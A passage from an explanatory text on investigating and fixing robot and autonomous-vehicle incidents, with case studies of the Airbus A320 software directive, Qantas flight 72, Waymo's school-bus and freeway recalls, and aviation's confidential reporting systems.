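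The two aims conflict less if the law treats mistakes and concealment differently. The paralegal who misread a message made an honest error, and Quinn Emanuel recommended adding a second reviewer with engineering knowledge to prevent such errors. A company that knowingly leaves its report incomplete is concealing information. Prosecutors can also reward openness, as they did when they gave Cruise credit for publishing the internal investigation, making witnesses available and sharing some privileged documents. But Cruise could have kept Quinn Emanuel's report secret, and the public would then know much less about the accident.

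Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, and it states that their purpose is not to establish blame or liability. The United States has no comparable body for factory and home robots, and OSHA investigates mainly to find out whether an employer broke the rules. A robot company can adopt some of the same protections itself by appointing an investigator who does not report to the team that built the robot, and by promising in writing not to punish anyone for an honest mistake that they report promptly. The promise should not cover deleting logs or leaving known facts out of a report.

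## Fixing the cause and checking that the fix worked

A finding improves safety only when someone changes the machine, its software or the way people use it. The team must then check the change, because a fix can leave a second cause untouched or break something that used to work. Airbus and Waymo both had to make fixes in late 2025 after trouble with a new software release. Airbus had airlines return thousands of aircraft to older software within days. Waymo updated its robotaxis that November, and a year later American regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

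### From finding to change

Suppose the warehouse robot hits a worker's trolley, and investigators trace the collision to the double freeze from the earlier example, where one good frame between two 0.4 s freezes resets the monitor.

The team first restricts the robot while engineers work on a proper fix. In the incident, the robot was moving at 1.5 m/s and took about 1.1 s to start braking, including its normal 0.3 s for detection and decision. At 1.0 m/s, with the same delay, it would stop after 1.43 m, well short of a person 2.0 m ahead. It would also stop in time after three short freezes in a row, but not four. The team can impose a 1.0 m/s limit in minutes, though trips would take up to 50% longer. Somebody also has to decide what evidence will justify lifting the limit, or it will be lifted under pressure to speed up deliveries.

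For the permanent fix, engineers change the monitor to add up the old images over the last second instead of starting again after each good frame. With the same 0.5 s limit, the alarm would come about 0.53 s into the incident. If the alarm triggers the brakes directly, the robot stops after about 1.55 m, within the 1.65 m its written response allows. Telling workers to watch out for the robot would be a much weaker remedy, since people forget instructions and the robot would still be unsafe.

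The team then adds the incident to the test library as a new fault model. Engineers should run this test on the old software first, because if the old software passes, the test doesn't reproduce the incident and can't show that the fix works. They also need to test variations the fix wasn't written for, such as 0.2 s freezes separated by two good frames, preferably chosen by a colleague who hasn't seen the new code. These variations matter even more if the team has retrained a learned model on recordings of the incident, since the model may have learned to handle only that one aisle.

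Next, the team reruns the old drills, including the hours without any fault. The new monitor will react to harmless glitches that the old one ignored, and if false alarms rise from 4 to 30 in 20 hours, the fix may have made things worse.

The safety case needs revising too. It probably contained a claim such as "the monitor detects a frozen camera within 0.5 s", which the incident disproved. The team has to re-examine everything that relied on the claim, including stopping distances and the size of the area people must stay out of. It should also check the laser scanner's monitor, which may reset in the same way.

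Finally, the team chooses a measure to watch in service and decides in advance which result would make it withdraw the fix. If the robots used to hit something once every 1,000 hours on average, then 1,000 hours without a collision is weak evidence that the fix worked, because robots with an unchanged rate would have a 37 percent chance of the same result. After 3,000 hours without a collision, that chance falls to 5 percent. For rarer accidents, it is better to track something more frequent, such as how often the camera delivers old images and how close the robot then comes to an obstacle.

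### The A320 that pitched down

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air from Cancún to Newark when the nose of the Airbus A320 dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the accident board's records. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the NTSB's first estimate that the uncontrolled descent lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The descent probably happened as control switched between the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move surfaces on the tail and wings. JetBlue identified the second of these computers as faulty and replaced it.

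Airbus looked beyond the one faulty unit and found a weakness in computers running a recent software version called L104. It told airlines that solar flares could expose the weakness and, in the worst case, cause the elevators to move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. On 28 November, the day of Airbus's alert, European and American regulators issued emergency directives. The European directive required airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

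Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός για 6.000 Airbus λόγω ευπάθειας στο λογισμικό ελέγχου* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320 family. Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* reports that mechanics needed roughly two hours to restore the previous software version on about two-thirds of them, while hundreds of others were thought to need new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

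A simple calculation supports acting after a single upset with minor injuries. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, flies about 54,000 hours a day. At the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, that fleet would have one about every 50 years. Airbus had seen a milder form of this failure soon after the software's release. Even if only a small fraction of such upsets would destroy an aircraft, the rate of catastrophic failures was probably far above the limit.

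Some scientists doubted that the Sun caused the fault. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation that day was nowhere near strong enough to disturb aircraft electronics, and suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system instead. Particles from either source can flip a bit in a chip, which engineers call a single event upset. If only solar storms were dangerous, airlines could have kept L104 and grounded the aircraft during storms. But cosmic rays arrive all the time, so every flight with L104 would carry some risk, which is a reason for a stricter directive.

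Aircraft designers have long known about bit flips. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, software safety engineer Daniels (2026) explains the usual defences. Several computers make the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong, and the software can keep spare copies of its critical data. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, his team stored three copies so the software could detect a corrupted one and restore it from the others. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without such copies or checks by the other computers, though he calls this a guess.

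The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Its latest account lists the ELAC software design only as a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment. Investigators have examined the computers at the French plant of Thales, which made them, and have sent other parts of the aircraft to their makers for testing. If one of those parts turns out to be the main cause, the return to older software may have removed only a contributing cause, or no cause at all.

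Engineers could test the fix directly by flipping bits in an ELAC on a test bench, first with L104 and then with the older version, L103+. If the elevators move only with L104, the return to L103+ protects against bit flips wherever the particles come from. Airbus may have run this test, but Daniels noted in May 2026 that the company had released no further information.

The old version had already flown for a long time without this trouble, which gives it a big advantage over a newly written one. But by going back to it, the airlines lose whatever L104 was meant to improve. Daniels assumes that Airbus will eventually bring the new functions back in a form that bit flips cannot upset. That version will need the bit-flip tests as well as the older drills.

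### Qantas flight 72 and a fix for an unknown trigger

A redesign can help even when nobody can find the original trigger, as an earlier Airbus accident shows. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 pitched down twice, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the upset to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which had begun sending brief false spikes in its readings, including the angle of attack. To filter out such spikes, the flight control computers ignored a reading that jumped away from the others and used the last good value for 1.2 s, then went back to the live readings. If another spike was present just as the 1.2 s ended, the false value got through. The computers then reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down.

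Like the Airbus design, the warehouse robot's monitor copes with a single glitch but fails when glitches recur at the wrong interval. Airbus had not fully considered frequent spikes in its original safety analysis, and its design would have passed a drill that injected one spike at a time.

Airbus first changed the crew procedure, telling pilots to switch off an air data unit that showed these symptoms. On 27 December 2008, another Qantas A330 had the same failure. The crew followed the new procedure, and the aircraft returned to Perth without pitching down. Airbus then rewrote the filter in the flight control computers so that repeated spikes could no longer get through.

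The bureau never established why the air data unit failed. It considered a particle strike but had too little evidence to confirm one. It knew of only three such failures in more than 128 million hours of operation, so waiting for another to learn more was not realistic. The new filter works whatever causes the spikes, so it is a stronger remedy than a better air data unit would have been. The A320 directive was a more modest fix that removed the suspected software. A replacement for L104 that tolerated corrupted data would be closer to the Qantas redesign.

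### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis often slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. The feature had been harmless until another part of the software changed. Rerunning old drills before a release can catch this kind of fault.

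| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case, a car that slows to 5 mph and passes a bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
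| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after wrong advice from a remote assistant |
| 25 March | Another Austin case, which the NTSB also investigates |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query, a review of whether the fix was adequate |

A software recall is a formal admission of a safety defect and doesn't bring cars back to a garage. In this case, Waymo had finished updating the cars before it filed the recall. The filing mentions "successful validation" without describing the tests. The update also included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so even a clear improvement would not show which change had caused it.

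Waymo did not adopt the interim restriction that the Austin school district requested. The district had documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses, and it asked the company to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading children. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those times or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to stop because it believed its recent fixes were enough.

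Waymo's position had some merit. No collision had occurred, and the cars could still detect children and brake for them. Human drivers also often pass stopped buses, so replacing robotaxis with human drivers for a few hours a day might not have helped. But Waymo had already given one assurance that turned out to be wrong, and it could have kept its cars off the bus routes during loading times until a month had passed without a violation in simulation or in the rest of the service area.

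The violation of 12 January shows why the fix was incomplete. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a four-lane street. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

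Waymo's recall had dealt with cars that moved off because of a wrong prediction. That fix could not have prevented this case, in which the car moved off because a person gave it wrong advice. Some earlier cases may have had yet another cause. Atlanta's schools reported six violations between May and November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and the August release can't have caused any that happened before it reached the cars.

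A useful drill would therefore start from the hazard, "car passes a bus that is loading children", and inject each fault known to cause it. To test the remote assistants, the drill would send them pictures of buses with glare on the lights or a half-hidden stop arm, mixed in with ordinary requests, and count the wrong answers. If 1 answer in 100 is wrong and the fleet asks 50 such questions a week, the fleet gets a wrong answer about every two weeks. Asking a second assistant helps less than it seems to, because both see the same poor picture. A safer design would require the car to stay put whenever its own cameras show an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

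### Did the fix work?

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded early in 2026 that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. The later cases in Austin support him, including one on 25 March reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. NHTSA has opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

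That shows the hazard remained, but not that the fix achieved nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year has passed since. Waymo's filing lists 12 citations linked to the defect in about seven weeks. At that rate, there would have been about 60 more in the roughly 36 school weeks between the fix and the recall query. If there were only 20, the weekly rate would have fallen by two-thirds, even though most incidents would have come after the fix. Waymo's fleet also grew during the year, so the drop per car would be even larger.

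Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is fairly good evidence of progress, since at the old pace Waymo would probably have received more than 30 citations in that time. But a citation requires a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby, and somebody willing to pursue it, so citations can fall even if the cars haven't changed.

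The right measure is the share of encounters with a loading bus in which the car drives on too early. Waymo can count the encounters its software recognises, but a car that fails to recognise a bus records no encounter, so Waymo would need the schools' camera footage to find those cases. If Waymo and the school districts had agreed on this measure in November 2025, the query might have been unnecessary or might have come in February.

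### Other Waymo recalls in 2026

Waymo did impose restrictions quickly in other cases, and it still struggled to keep the hazards from returning.

| Defect | What prompted the recall | Interim restriction | Fix and later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | On 20 April, an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed and drove in | The same day, Waymo excluded weather and places with a high risk of flooding | Final fix still in development when Waymo filed. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets |
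| Freeway construction zones | Six cases in Phoenix in April, then seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May | Freeway driving limited in April, and again in May | Update rolled out 16 to 29 June, with freeway driving resuming from 25 June. More cars entered closed lanes by November |
| Closed freeway lanes | The later cases | Freeway driving halted across the United States | In development |
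| Police directing traffic | A collision after something briefly hid an officer whose directions the car had followed | None reported | Update completed on 6 November |

The flood recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), shows the right order of work. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the event and decided on a recall four days later, while engineers were still developing the permanent fix. But the restriction depended on Waymo knowing where water would collect, and the trouble in May suggests that it did not always know.

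Waymo describes two rounds of correction in its construction-zone recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). After cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved its information about planned closures and its response to them. A month later, cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo traced this partly to software that prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone. Better information about closures was a reasonable remedy for the Phoenix cases but did little about the San Francisco ones, just as the school-bus fix did not address an assistant's mistake.

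After the November cases, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban stays until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. Waymo then halted freeway service nationwide and filed the last two recalls in the table on 19 November, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. Together they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes.

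A team can avoid some of this by keeping an investigation open after it fixes the cause of the last case, until it has tested every route to the hazard that it can think of. It also helps if the person who lifts a restriction is not the person who wants the machines back at work.

### How aviation spreads a lesson

When a company fixes a fault in its own machines, the same fault can remain in its competitors' machines. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The accident led to NASA's confidential reporting system.

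NASA's staff remove the names from each report, look for urgent hazards, and alert the FAA or whoever else can fix them. They also put the anonymous reports in a public database, which now draws on about two million submissions. Airlines run their own reporting schemes, and many analyse recorder data from routine flights to find, for example, an airport where crews often approach too fast. Since 2007, a shared programme has combined such data from many airlines. The research organisation MITRE holds the data instead of the FAA, so that airlines need not fear being punished for what they contribute.

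The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the government and industry formed in the late 1990s, uses this evidence to choose safety changes. Its members include the FAA, NASA, manufacturers, airlines and unions. They study groups of accidents with similar causes, estimate how much of the risk each possible remedy would remove, select the most effective ones and check whether airlines adopt them. One early priority was crashes in which crews flew aircraft into the ground while in control. The remedies included better terrain warnings and approach procedures.

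The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, and the FAA credits the team's work along with new aircraft, new regulations and other efforts. Nobody can separate these contributions, because airlines adopted many of them at the same time and there was no comparison group. The evidence for individual remedies is better. For instance, terrain warnings address one type of accident, which became much rarer among the airlines that fitted them.

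Collecting reports does little to prevent accidents unless someone acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had been less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Evidence of the danger had been available for years, but nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on it.

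### What driverless and robot companies share

Driverless-car companies share mostly what the law requires. NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives, with some details removed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report on a Waymo car that entered an Austin junction in May 2026 while police officers were directing traffic, and collided with another car. A competitor could build a test from it, even though the exact date and street names are missing.

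Recall filings are often more useful because they may explain the cause. Any company whose cars stop for school buses can read Waymo's school-bus filing and test whether its cars would drive off too soon. But the filings arrive late. Waymo's first known case was on 22 September 2025, and its filing came 11 weeks later. NHTSA's crash reports cover only impacts, so during those weeks other companies had to rely on news reports and the schools' cameras.

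Remote assistants, safety operators and the engineers who work on these cars have no equivalent of NASA's reporting system. This is a serious gap because assistants see many of the near misses that never reach a regulator. An assistant who has answered "No" to a question about a school bus can tell the employer but has no protected way to warn anyone else. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how the companies use remote assistants.

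Robot companies share even less. The Machine Record keeps a public register of incidents, but it relies heavily on news coverage, so it misses incidents that reporters don't hear about and can repeat errors in the coverage. For example, its entry on Waymo's November recalls cites a report of 3,871 vehicles, which is the number from the June recall, while Rivers gives 4,488.

Surgical robots are an exception, because American law requires their manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) studied 10,624 reports from 14 years. They found 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and thousands of malfunctions, such as burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into patients. The reports often lacked the detail needed to identify a cause,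 and they could not be used to calculate reliable rates without the number of operations at each hospital. Even so, no researcher could do a comparable study of warehouse robots or humanoids today.

Companies often object that sharing would reveal trade secrets or help people sue them. Sharing a fault model avoids much of the trade secret problem. The makers of the warehouse robot could describe the double freeze in one sentence, without revealing any code or naming the customer, and every other manufacturer could inject that fault the same week. The legal objection is harder to answer. Aviation dealt with it through confidentiality and limited protection from penalties, and robot companies would need a regulator or a trusted third party to provide the same.
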